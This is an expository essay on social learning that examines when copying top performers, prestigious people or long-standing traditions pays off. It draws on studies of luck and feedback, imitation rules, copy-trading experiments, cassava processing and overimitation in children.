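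A player who wins all 50 rounds almost certainly won a single round that then repeated itself, because a player with separate rounds will practically never win them all. His record therefore contains only one piece of evidence, and the chance that he is skilled is only 60%. A player with 30 wins must have had separate rounds, so his record contains 50 pieces of evidence, and the chance that he is skilled is 98%.

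Denrell and Liu simulated five million players who varied in skill and in how much each round's result depended on earlier ones. According to a summary by the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the most skilled players averaged about 40 successes. Above that, skill fell as successes rose, so the players with 50 were not the most skilled. The researchers compared this to the career of Bill Gates, whose mother knew the chairman of IBM. That connection helped Microsoft get an early contract, and customers then kept choosing its software because it worked with what they already had. In their account, Gates was talented, but someone who copied him would not get the same start.

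The reversal requires two conditions. Liu and Tsay explain that skill must vary less than the strength of the feedback, or differences in skill would still dominate. The observer must also not know how strong the feedback is in each case. Denrell and Liu, in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, give an example where this second condition fails. If everyone knows that customers in some industry strongly prefer whatever other customers use, observers learn nothing new about the strength of the feedback from a huge market share, and the 2012 argument doesn't apply.

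The best-known evidence for the reversal is an analysis, reported by Liu and Tsay, of 8,297 acts on the American *Billboard* 100-song chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45, on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, and Liu and Tsay advise record companies to sign this second group. They cite the Korean performer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" spread far more widely than expected, as an example of success that combined early luck with strong word of mouth.

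It is surprising that these acts did worse, because the publicity from a top-20 hit ought to help the next single. But a chart position measures popularity and is only indirect evidence of talent. A record company might also hurry out a weak follow-up to a big hit, which would produce the same pattern even if the musicians were equally able. The finding is a good reason not to expect a repeat of an exceptional hit, but it is weaker evidence that the musicians behind it know less about making records than those who peaked at number 25.

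When the feedback is strong but equally strong for everyone, the most popular products are the best on average, but fairly popular ones may be worse than some that sell less. A mediocre product that gets an early lead can become fairly popular, but it rises no further because some customers notice its quality. A good product that gets an early lead goes to the top, while one that misses it stays below the mediocre product.

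Denrell and Liu found this pattern in action and adventure films, where average viewer ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again. There was no dip for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas and so depend less on a big early push. Liu and Tsay looked for the same pattern in academic articles by asking 680 management researchers and 943 psychologists to choose between pairs of well-known papers in their own fields. Management papers with about 250 to 400 citations won fewer votes than some papers with fewer citations. In psychology, the curve only flattened. Each survey covered just 64 papers, and the respondents were volunteers, some of whom may have voted for names they recognised, so the results are suggestive at best. Both studies count against a simple rule that extreme success deserves the most suspicion. Liu stated that rule in an interview for Warwick Business School's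 *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*, saying of the most successful that "they are probably the luckiest", which can be true even if they are also the most skilled.

Feedback also affects how a copier should interpret the order of someone's results. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) examine when a failure followed by a success is more impressive than two successes. Suppose that skilled people succeed at their first attempt 60% of the time and unskilled people 40%. A first success attracts money and help, after which the skilled succeed 90% of the time and the unskilled 80%. After a first failure, the figures are 30% and 10%. If skilled and unskilled people are equally common, someone who succeeded twice has a 63% chance of being skilled, while someone who failed and then succeeded has a 67% chance. The person with the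 worse record is more likely to be skilled because he succeeded without the help that follows a first success.

### Where the best performer is still the best choice

None of this matters much where skill varies a lot and results measure it well, as in the arrowhead and network games described earlier. If reliability is 90%, the top scorer among 1,000 people has an expected skill of 3.1, compared with 3.2 for the most skilled person. The reversal also disappears quite easily. In the example with two levels of luck, if skill had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, expected skill would be 1.4 for someone who scored 2.5 and 2.1 for someone who scored 4.5, and it would keep rising at higher scores.

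In some fields, people's results differ enormously. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of the companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of their total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. If gaps like these mostly reflect skill, someone who avoids copying top performers because he distrusts extreme results may miss the few people who are much better than everyone else.

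We can't tell from the size of the gaps whether they reflect skill, because one success can make the next more likely, which can also turn small differences into very large ones. It is more useful to know whether the same people do best again when they start over, or whether someone could have picked them out beforehand. Daniel and Todd ask the second question too.

Even in fields with a good deal of feedback, doing better is usually a good sign overall. In Liu and Tsay's survey, the correlation between a paper's citations and its votes was 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The dip affected only part of the range. So someone who knows nothing about how luck works in a field should still prefer high performers to average ones, but can reasonably stop looking for the single highest score. A person who has done well five times in different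 conditions is usually a safer choice, at least to watch, than one who set the record in a single attempt. High performers are not necessarily better people to ask for advice, since in *Tips From the Top* the best performers' advice helped no more than anyone else's.

### The failures nobody sees

Someone choosing whom to copy can only compare the people he can find. In 2003 Denrell argued that managers form false beliefs about what makes a company succeed because the companies they can observe are the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Leaving out the failures makes risky practices look better than it does other practices, because risky practices produce more disasters as well as more big successes, and managers don't see the companies that failed.

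Suppose 100 farmers plant a mixture of crops and earn 50 each. Another 100 borrow money and plant only pineapple. Forty of them earn 100 each, and the other sixty earn nothing, lose their land and move to the city. The pineapple farmers earned 40 on average, less than those who planted a mixture. But a newcomer who arrives a few years later finds 100 farmers who plant a mixture and earn 50 each, and 40 who plant only pineapple and earn 100 each. The richest farmers all grow only pineapple, so success bias leads him to copy them.

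Payoff bias leads him to the same mistake, because the average leaves out the sixty who failed. More observations of the same kind don't help. He needs to know how many people started, and even a rough answer from an old neighbour would show that the crop ruined more than half of those who tried it.

Stories about the survivors can mislead a copier. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out. They call a bold decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Denrell also conceded that counting the failures is not enough to establish what causes success, since results depend on many things at once and partly on chance. A copier who finds out about the sixty ruined farmers knows that planting only pineapple is risky, but not what the other forty did differently, if anything.

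Copying someone who has survived for a very long time is often a safe choice, but not always. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated an industry to find out when it fails. Each of the fifty firms had either high skill, worth 1, or low skill, worth 0, plus some luck. In every period, the worst-performing 10% closed and new firms replaced them. The share of skilled firms rose steadily if each firm got fresh luck every period. It also rose if firms kept the luck they started with and that luck followed a bell curve. But if firms kept their luck and extremely good luck was fairly common, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

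The decline occurs because only firms with extremely high performance survive for 100 periods in this simulation. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that performs at 3 has a 92% probability of being skilled, and one that performs at 10 is almost certainly skilled. With the other kind of luck that Denrell and colleagues used, the probability peaks at 72% for a performance of about 1.6. It falls to 67% at 3 and 55% at 10, because a stroke of luck worth 10 is nearly as common as one worth 9. How impressive a long record is therefore depends on how many separate tests it contains. A farm that has survived droughts, pests and a collapse in prices has a more impressive record than one that has lived for decades off a single lucky land deal.

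A copier might also try to find good demonstrators early, before luck and reputation have accumulated. A review of research on top performers in science, sport, music and other fields suggests that this is difficult (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025). World-class performers had progressed more slowly in their early years, and had practised a wider range of disciplines, than people who ended up just below them. Ranking both groups by early results would therefore have tended to put the future world-class performers lower.

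That comparison leaves out most people who progressed slowly, because they never came near the top. It still gives a good reason not to dismiss a slow starter, and to be careful about copying the training of a twelve-year-old champion. But it can't show that slow progress improves a beginner's chances, because the slow starters who reached a high level must have had something else in their favour to get there.

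### Reputation in place of results

Prestige can guide a copier who can't see results, as in the earlier example of the hunters. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the standard theory of why this might work. People who can recognise skill want to be near skilled individuals, to watch them and ask questions. In exchange for access, they offer respect, attention, gifts and favours. A newcomer who can't judge skill can see who receives this treatment, and so can use the judgement of people who know more.

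*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* used the online quiz mentioned earlier to test two predictions of the theory. People should use prestige only when it comes from someone's knowledge of who is successful, and only when they can't see success for themselves. Players in 30 groups of up to ten answered 100 two-choice questions on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. On any question, a player could answer or ask to use another player's answer. Nobody learned which answers were right. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in the first 40 questions, so it came from the players' own choices rather than from the experimenters.

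Ten groups played under each of three conditions. The last column of the table gives the study's model-based estimate of the chance that, in the last 60 questions, a player who wanted to copy chose to see how often the others had been copied.

| Condition | What copiers saw in the first 40 questions | What they could choose to see in the last 60 | Chose prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random player numbers | Player numbers or prestige | 83% |
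| Prestige | Scores | Player numbers or prestige | 96% |
| Success | Scores | Earlier scores or prestige | 3% |

Players clearly preferred scores to prestige when they could see both, and used prestige when it was the only informative cue. In the control condition, prestige was uninformative because it recorded only whom people had picked based on a random number. The experimenters had predicted that players there would have no preference. The plausible range, about 44% to 97%, is consistent with that prediction, but it fits a strong preference for uninformative prestige at least as well. So the experiment supports the claim that people prefer direct evidence of success much better than the claim that they ignore uninformative prestige.

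Prestige did not reliably improve scores. Players averaged 69.7% in the prestige condition, 69.5% in the success condition and 66.9% in the control condition, and the differences could be due to chance. Players copied too rarely for it to affect their scores much. In the last 60 questions, players in the prestige condition copied only 13.5% of the time. Even if each copied answer had been 15 percentage points more likely to be right, copying would have added only about two points to their scores.

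The quiz also shows that the theory works only if some people can recognise skill, because otherwise others have no judgement to rely on. The three best players, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in the control condition, where nobody could see scores. Others copied them only two, three and five times in the whole game. In 16 of the 20 groups whose members could see scores at first, at least one player was copied more than ten times, compared with only two of the ten control groups.

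Results from other experiments are mixed. In one from the same paper, adults designing an artefact on a computer could see how long others had supposedly spent looking at each player. The researchers had made these viewing times up, but participants relied on them as often as on actual scores. The scores appeared only in the final trials, and by then participants may have got used to using the viewing times. In another experiment, Canadian children were more likely to copy the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched than those of an adult they had ignored. But in a larger study, the demonstrator's prestige made no difference to whether children copied pointless actions.

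Prestige can become a less reliable sign of skill when people copy one another's respect. Suppose that each villager who compares two farmers has a 60% chance of recognising the better one. If nine villagers judge separately, the farmer most of them prefer is the better one 73% of the time. If eight of them instead copy the first villager's choice, the winner has nine admirers but is the better farmer only 60% of the time. A newcomer can't tell these two villages apart by counting admirers, and would have to ask them what they have seen of the man's farming.

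Prestige can also carry over to activities in which the person has no special skill, but it doesn't always. In a study of clubs and other established groups in Cornwall, by members of the same research team, people chose a member to play a bonus quiz round for the group. They chose the member with the highest quiz score, even though they couldn't see the scores, over the member they respected most for things like chess or rowing. People may therefore consider what someone's prestige is based on, though the researchers note that this still needs a direct test.

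People may learn from experience whether to trust reputation, as the players in Schultner and colleagues' 2025 experiments learned whether to follow others' choices and payoffs. If so, newcomers to a village where respected farmers really are better should learn to follow them. But a farmer gets only one harvest a year. If he follows the most respected man in the village and has a good harvest, then at a reliability of one quarter he learns very little about whether respect is a good guide.

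## Deciding how strongly to respond to a better result

A farmer who follows the rule economists call "imitate if better" switches to a neighbour's crop whenever the neighbour earned more, however small the difference. This rule can make a whole village poorer, even though the farmers who follow it copy only people who earned more than they did.

Suppose a safe crop always yields 0.5. A risky crop yields 0.6 in 80% of seasons and nothing in the others, so it averages 0.48. A safe grower who looks at a risky grower sees a better result 80% of the time, and switches. A risky grower who looks at a safe grower switches only if his crop has failed, which happens 20% of the time. In a large village where every farmer looks at one other farmer each season, the risky crop will spread from 10% of farmers to about 94% in eight seasons. It spreads despite its lower average because farmers who follow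 this rule respond to how often one crop beats the other, but not to the size of the difference, which is 0.1 when the risky crop succeeds and 0.5 when it fails.

### Switching in proportion to the difference

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (working paper 1996, journal version 1998), Schlag looked for rules that avoid this problem. In his model, people repeatedly choose between the same actions, whose payoffs depend partly on chance but stay within a known range. After each round, a person sees what one other person did and earned, but remembers nothing from earlier rounds.

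Schlag called a rule "improving" if it never lowers a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoffs of the actions and however many people currently use each one. This expectation is an average over all the positions the person might occupy in the population. An improving rule may therefore lead someone who already has the best action to give it up, as long as others gain at least as much as that person loses. If everyone uses the rule, the population's average payoff is never expected to fall.

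This requirement rules out switching to an action one has not just seen, so an improving rule has to be imitative. The other person's action might be exactly as good as one's own, while every unseen action might give the lowest possible payoff, in which case switching to an unseen action could only do harm.

It also determines how strongly people must respond. Suppose the safe crop pays 0.5, and the risky crop pays 0.6 in five seasons out of six and nothing in the other, so both average 0.5. Farmers should move towards the risky crop on balance if it succeeds slightly more often than this, and away from it if it succeeds slightly less often. At five in six, the two movements must therefore cancel out. Successes are five times as common as failures, so each failure must push farmers away five times as strongly as each success attracts them. A failure leaves the risky grower 0.5 behind the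 safe one, and a success puts him 0.1 ahead, so the strength of the response must be proportional to the difference in payoffs. The same argument works for any other set of payoffs.

Schlag's theorem states this for every pair of payoffs. If one person earned *x* from one action and another earned *y* from a different action, then

(chance that the first switches to the second's action) − (chance that the second switches to the first's) = σ × (*y* − *x*),

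where σ is a constant for each pair of actions. It can't be larger than 1 divided by the range of possible payoffs, because a probability can't be larger than 1. The larger σ is, the faster the average payoff rises, so the best rules use the largest value allowed. One of them is proportional imitation, under which a person never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with probability

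(their payoff − own payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

With payoffs between 0 and 1, a safe grower who sees a successful risky grower switches with a probability of 0.1. The risky crop succeeds 80% of the time, so a safe grower's overall chance of switching is 0.08. A risky grower whose crop has failed switches with a probability of 0.5. The risky crop fails 20% of the time, so a risky grower's overall chance of switching is 0.10. On balance, farmers now move towards the safe crop. The difference between the two overall chances is 0.02, which equals the difference between the crops' average payoffs.

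Another rule produces the same net movement without using the neighbour's payoff. A person adopts the action she sees with a probability proportional to how far her own payoff fell short of the maximum. In the example, safe growers would switch 50% of the time and risky growers 52% of the time. This rule could be useful where a farmer can see what his neighbour planted but not what the neighbour earned, but it causes a lot of pointless switching. Schlag preferred proportional imitation because, among the best rules, it requires the least switching and makes the population's average payoff vary least.

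### How far the theorem applies

Proportional imitation can be very slow. In the example, the risky crop would take about 110 seasons to fall from half of the village to a tenth. The delay does little harm, because the crops' averages differ by only 0.02. If they differed by 0.3, the same fall would take about seven seasons.

The speed also depends on the assumed range of payoffs. A farmer who believes that payoffs could reach 10 instead of 1 will switch a tenth as often. If there is no upper limit, the only improving rules are those like "never switch", which leave the average payoff unchanged. If the farmer assumes too narrow a range, the formula will often give a probability above 1, and he will in effect follow "imitate if better" again.

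The simpler rule, "imitate if better", works well in some conditions. The crop with the higher average payoff also gives the better result more often if luck adds or subtracts the same amounts, with the same probabilities, for every crop. And if people can see average payoffs instead of single results, "imitate if better" is the best rule. A farmer who has ten seasons of results for both crops has good reason to respond more strongly than one who has seen a single harvest. Proportional imitation is meant for someone who knows almost nothing and wants to avoid a rule that would sometimes make things worse.

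Villagers who only copy each other never discover a new crop, so the most they can achieve is for everyone to grow the best crop that somebody was already growing. In practice, people don't copy this strictly. Schlag describes an earlier experiment by the economist Marcin Malawski in which over 30% of participants switched to actions other than the one they had just observed. When Schlag and Malawski later looked at the data informally, they found that the difference between a participant's own payoff and the other person's influenced switching.

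The theorem also assumes that each person sees only one other result. In a companion paper, *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) allowed people to see two and found that no single rule is then best in every situation. He recommended a modified form of proportional imitation. A person still copies only those who did better than her, and is more likely to copy the better of the two. But the more one of them earned, the less likely she is to copy the other.

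Copying the best result in view, including one's own, is not an improving rule in this setting either. Suppose the safe crop always pays 0.2, while the risky one pays 1 in 30% of seasons and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.3. If each farmer looks at two others and copies the best of the three results, the risky crop will die out despite its higher average, because it fails too often for people to keep growing it.

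### When copying at random does better

A farmer who sees many people's results faces the opposite danger, because at least one of those people has probably been very lucky. Suppose one option always pays 1, while a gamble has a 10% chance of paying 5 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble averages 0.5, half as much as the sure option. If the farmer sees equal numbers of people using each, "imitate the best" leads him to choose the gamble whenever at least one gambler has won.

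| Gamblers he sees | Chance that he copies a gambler |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

If he copied someone at random, he would choose the gamble 50% of the time. So "imitate the best" is better than random copying when he sees up to six gamblers, and worse when he sees seven or more. In the earlier examples where the top scorer was the best person to copy, luck was equally variable for everyone. Here the top scorer's results vary so much because of his method.

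The "Compare Means" rule, which chooses the option with the highest average payoff, does much better in this case. With ten people using each option, the gamble's average is higher than the sure option's only if at least three gamblers win, which happens 7% of the time. The averages are equal another 19% of the time.

But Compare Means can do worse than copying at random when nearly everyone already uses the better option. Suppose that nineteen of twenty farmers grow pineapple, which gives a good harvest in 60% of seasons, and one grows maize, which gives an equally valuable harvest in 40%. Someone who copies a farmer at random will choose maize 5% of the time. Someone who compares averages will choose it 40% of the time, because whenever the one maize grower has a good harvest, maize has a perfect average, while some of the pineapple growers have almost certainly failed.

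Baldini (2012), in *Success-biased social learning*, found in a general model with two options that learners who copy success tend to favour whichever option is rare. They do worse than random copiers when the better option is common and payoffs are at least mildly random. In his evolutionary version, copying success failed to replace random copying when selection was fairly weak or conditions were fairly stable, and sometimes it could not spread at all. Stability probably matters because it gives the better option time to become common, which helps random copiers even though they ignore payoffs.

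The farmer could avoid the mistake by giving the single maize harvest less weight than the nineteen pineapple harvests. The number of people who grow a crop is also evidence for it, as long as they chose it for a reason.

### Copying winners and taking risks

People often copy the top performer, even when better information is available. In the experiments in *Imitation and luck* (Offerman and Schotter, 2009), people made a risky decision after looking at the choices of others who had faced the same problem. An earlier version of the paper (2007) describes a ranking of these earlier participants by success. People mostly looked at and copied risk takers who had been lucky, although they could have picked participants whose results would help them work out the right answer.

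One of the tasks was a takeover game. In its usual form, a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value, and the owner, who does know, accepts any bid that at least matches it. Suppose the company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. If the owner accepts a bid of 80, the company is worth 40 to the owner on average and 60 to the buyer, who loses 20. The buyer loses a quarter of any accepted bid on average, so the best bid is zero. But a bid of 80 can earn up to 40, while a bid of 20 can earn at most 10, so the people with the highest profits will mostly be those who bid high and were lucky.

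In one bidding game, copying worsened the winner's curse, the mistake of bidding too much. In another version of the game, where people tend to bid too little, copying helped. So copying moved people towards riskier choices whether or not they were already taking enough risk.

Many online brokers now let a customer automatically repeat another customer's trades. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested this service with 176 participants recruited from a student pool in Heidelberg. Each person chose one of four assets, then watched its price for up to 40 periods and could sell at any time. One asset stayed at 100. The riskiest rose 10% or fell 3% each period, and also had a 4% chance each period of crashing to 50 and staying there, which made the chance of a crash about 80% over all 40 periods. Someone who held this asset to the end could expect about 118, compared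 with 122 for a much less risky asset that rose 5% or fell 4%.

Everyone played two rounds. A baseline group of 80 people played both without seeing anyone else's results. Before the second round, another 48 people saw a ranking of the baseline group's first-round choices and earnings. A further 48 saw the same ranking and could press a button to copy someone on it, in which case they received whatever that person had earned in the second round.

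In the third group, which had a copy button, 17 people (35%) copied someone. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied someone who had held the riskiest asset. In the second round, 32.5% of the baseline group chose that asset, compared with 48% of those who saw only the ranking. Of those with the button, 65% either chose it or copied someone who had held it in the first round. People with the button also looked at less of the ranking, with 29% seeing only the top five earners, compared with 4% of those without it.

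People who made more cautious choices between simple lotteries at the start were more likely to copy, perhaps because they thought following a successful trader was safer than choosing for themselves. The evidence for this link is fairly weak, because only 48 people had the button and the link was less clear when the researchers allowed for other differences between them.

The copiers did not earn less than the others. The group with the copy button had the highest average earnings, mostly because the top earner unexpectedly switched to the milder asset in the second round and did well with it. Apesteguia and colleagues argue that copying was still harmful because people took more risk than they wanted. They base this partly on the lottery choices, but these may be a poor guide to how much risk people wanted, since 41% of all participants had already chosen an asset riskier than their lottery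 in the first round. The comparison with the baseline group is stronger evidence that rankings and copying increase risk taking.

### Evidence from trading platforms

Copiers on real platforms choose from far more traders than the 80 in the experiment, so the top performers have probably had more extreme luck. In May 2018, Apesteguia and colleagues collected data on nearly 194,000 ranked users of eToro, one of the largest platforms. Fewer than 2% of them had any copiers. Among those who did, the most copied 5% accounted for about 93% of all copying relationships.

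Some platforms rank traders by the share of their trades that made a profit, which has the same flaw as "imitate if better". Suppose a trader gains 1 on 95% of his trades and loses 30 on the rest. He loses 0.55 per trade on average, but has a 36% chance of making 20 trades in a row without a loss. A 2014 study of trading data, which Apesteguia and colleagues summarise, found that copied trades were more likely to make a profit than ordinary ones, but earned less when they succeeded and usually lost more when they failed.

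The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, reviewed these services in *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025). The report notes that copy trading can give inexperienced people access to more skilled traders' strategies, usually for less than an adviser charges. It also warns that lead traders, the people being copied, may be unqualified, take more risk than a copier can afford, or change their strategy without notice. The top earner's switch in the Heidelberg experiment happened to help his copiers, but an unexpected change could just as easily have hurt them.

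Regulators have little direct evidence on how copying affects investors. Only two of the 31 bodies that answered IOSCO's survey had carried out or obtained research on it. One was the French regulator, for which Broihanne ran a laboratory experiment (*Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance*, 2023). According to IOSCO, the experiment found that copy trading encourages people to take more risk. The other, the Ontario Securities Commission, set up a simulated market in which people who could copy a "high performing" user traded 18% more in the stocks that the platform promoted.

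Rankings may affect trading even without a copy button. In an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a leaderboard of traders increased trading more among people who knew little about finance than among those who knew more. These experiments measured how people traded, so they don't show how much money copiers on real platforms gain or lose over several years.

### Seeing others without a ranking

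Seeing what other people do can also make investors more careful. In *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2014) created markets with two shares. Shares in an ice-cream maker paid 100 in hot weather, and shares in a glove maker paid 100 in cold weather. Each trader started every period with ten shares of one kind, and could earn the same in any weather by exchanging half of them for the other kind. The researchers measured each trader's risk as the difference between their holdings of the two shares.

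By the last of ten periods, traders who could see four others' portfolios held an average difference of 2.96 shares, compared with 4.60 for those who could see only their own. That is 36% less risk. The reduction disappeared when the researchers also gave a symbolic star to the top earner after each period, but traders remained careful when the star went to the lowest earner instead.

The display may explain why this result differs from the one in Heidelberg. Traders saw what each portfolio would earn in hot weather and in cold weather, so a risky portfolio looked risky even if it had just paid off. A ranking of past earnings shows only what happened. Few traders in the ice-cream market said they had tried to copy anyone, so the study is mainly evidence about seeing others and less about copying them.

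The result is also less certain than the 36% makes it look. The study ran only five markets of each kind, and a simple comparison of their averages over the last five periods showed no clear difference overall. The effect appears in an analysis of how risk changed over time, and the finding about the top earner's star depends on a jump in the last period.

### Avoiding what failed

The star for the lowest earner suggests another approach, which is to find out what failed and do something else. In the earlier example with ten people using each option, the lowest earner is almost certainly a gambler who got nothing. A copier who avoids that person's choice will almost always pick the sure option, which is better. If he followed "imitate the best", he would pick it only 35% of the time.

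But this rule makes people too cautious when the gamble is worth taking. If the prize were 20 instead of 5, the gamble would average 2, twice as much as the sure option. The lowest earner would still be a gambler, so the copier would still avoid the gamble. "Imitate the best" would now lead him to the better option 65% of the time.

In *Models and Anti-Models*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2006) compared copying success with avoiding failure, both in theory and in an experiment. When two options have equally variable payoffs, avoiding failure works better if most people use the worse option, because the biggest failure then probably comes from it. As people switch to the better option, avoiding failure becomes less useful, and copying success works better once most people have switched. In the village with nineteen pineapple growers and one maize grower, a newcomer who avoided the crop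 of a randomly chosen farmer with a bad harvest would wrongly choose maize about 92% of the time.

In the experiment, 72 students in Zurich chose between red and blue for 25 periods. One colour paid 38 points on average and the other 30, with a lot of random variation. Thirty students saw their own payoffs after every choice. The other 42 did not, but in each period they could find out which colour had given either the highest or the lowest payoff in a group of five students who saw theirs.

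These 42 students chose the better colour 77% of the time on average. They asked about the lowest payoff in roughly a quarter of cases. Asking about the highest would have been more useful from the second period on, because the five people they were watching were learning which colour was better. At first, students who asked about the lowest payoff mostly avoided the colour that had produced it. By the last period, they chose that colour about as often as they avoided it. This change makes some sense, because once nearly all of the five have settled on the better colour, the lowest payoff usually comes from that colour too.

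## Choosing what to copy: actions, reasons or advice

A newcomer who has chosen a successful pineapple grower to learn from still has to decide which of the grower's habits to copy. The grower spaces his plants in a certain way, fertilises in certain weeks, burns the old leaves, uses his uncle's hoe and starts planting on a Tuesday. Some of these habits produce his good harvests and others do nothing, and often neither the grower nor the newcomer knows which.

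Suppose the grower has ten habits, and his success depends on three of them together. A newcomer who copies five at random has a one in twelve chance of getting all three. Copying nine raises his chance to 70%, and he can be sure only if he copies all ten. This is the basic argument for copying a method whole. The argument is strongest for methods that Joseph Henrich, who helped develop the theory of prestige described earlier, calls "causally opaque", meaning that the people who follow them can't easily work out what each step is for or how the steps depend on one another.

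### The case of cassava

Henrich's best-known example comes from his book *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts at length. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live largely on "bitter" cassava, whose roots release cyanide. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) notes that they grow mainly this kind even though cassava with little cyanide is available. Bitter cassava yields well on poor soil, partly because the poison keeps insects away.

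Tukanoan women first scrape and grate the roots. According to an article in The Conversation, this breaks open the plant's cells, and two substances that were harmless inside them react and give off cyanide gas. The women then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the amount of cyanide fell at each stage. The early steps remove most of it, and the wait removes a small remainder that could still do harm over many years.

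Boiling alone would remove cassava's bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea. It would not prevent slow poisoning, which can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs after years of eating cassava that tastes fine. Henrich imagines a mother who examines the procedure, decides that its purpose is to remove the bitterness, and drops the steps that don't affect the taste. She saves a lot of time, because women spend about a quarter of their day on this work, but her family falls ill years or decades later.

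Her experiment was sensible, because she had a theory about what the steps were for and checked the result against it. But she was checking taste, and the harm came too late for her to connect it with what she had changed. She had probably never seen cyanide poisoning either, because her neighbours' method worked.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow the procedure on faith. Dufour told them that the final wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, both of which the Tukanoans prefer. The wait takes time but hardly any effort, while the hard work goes into the early steps, whose benefits a cook can taste. Mercier and Morin concede that people may like sour bread only because they grew up with it. They suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

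Their objection weakens cassava as evidence of blind faith, but the wait's protective purpose is still hidden from the cook, who would give a reason unrelated to poison. If she found a quicker way to make the bread sour, she would probably use it, and her family would lose their protection from the poison.

People may also drop a step they know to be important if they are desperate enough. A reader's comment on the essay by Mercier and Morin quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots straight from the fields. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that these farmers seemed to have acute poisoning, which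 is much easier to trace to its cause than slow poisoning.

The age of a method is some evidence that it is safe to copy, but weaker evidence that every step is useful. According to the essay from the University of Notre Dame, cultural evolution favours practices that help people survive and have children, which aren't necessarily the most efficient ones. A useless step that takes a minute can last for centuries because keeping it does little harm.

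### Form without function

Someone who copies everything they can see may still miss what matters. In a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman described Pacific islanders who had watched military aircraft bring in goods during the Second World War and wanted the aircraft to return. They laid out runways, lit fires alongside them and built a wooden hut for a controller, who wore pieces of wood for headphones, but no aircraft landed. Feynman's account simplifies these "cargo cults", which also had religious and political aims. He used it to criticise researchers who follow the outward procedures of science but aren't honest about what might be wrong with their results.

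The islanders in the story copied carefully, but the runway was only the visible part of a system that included factories, fuel and military orders. A newcomer who copies all ten of the grower's habits could fail in the same way if the grower's profits come from a contract with an exporter. Behavioural cloning can also fail this way, when a machine learns to respond to a cue that merely accompanied the expert's real reason for acting. A warning sign is that people respond to each failure by copying more exactly, without asking what else the demonstrator had.

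Copying everything wastes effort even when it works. If seven of the grower's ten habits do nothing and each takes two days a season, the newcomer works fourteen days a season for no benefit.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without its rationale may succeed while the situation stays the same, but will struggle to adapt it if the usual materials run out. It borrows Plato's example of a traveller who is better off knowing why a road leads to Larissa as well as which road to take. If the grower's fertiliser is no longer sold, a newcomer who knows what it supplied to the plants can look for a substitute.

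### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

People often copy steps even when they can see that the steps have no effect. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. A person showed them how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. She first removed a bolt on top and pushed the stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. Then she opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. One box was opaque, and another was identical but transparent, so observers could see the stick hit the barrier.

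Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table shows the median share of stick insertions into the useless hole.

| | Opaque first | Then clear | Clear first | Then opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59% | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| Children | 71% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless action when they couldn't see what it did, and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that had started with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. The children copied the useless action with both boxes.

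With only six chimpanzees and eight children in each half, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the two species differed greatly with the clear box. This may be partly because the demonstrator was human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species. Horner and Whiten also found in a pilot study that children thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room.

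Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried much harder to stop children from copying needless actions, which they call "overimitation". They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. An experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, then unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, and the children earned praise for saying the feather was "silly". The children then watched him add one needless step while opening an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle, and opened it themselves while he was out of the room.

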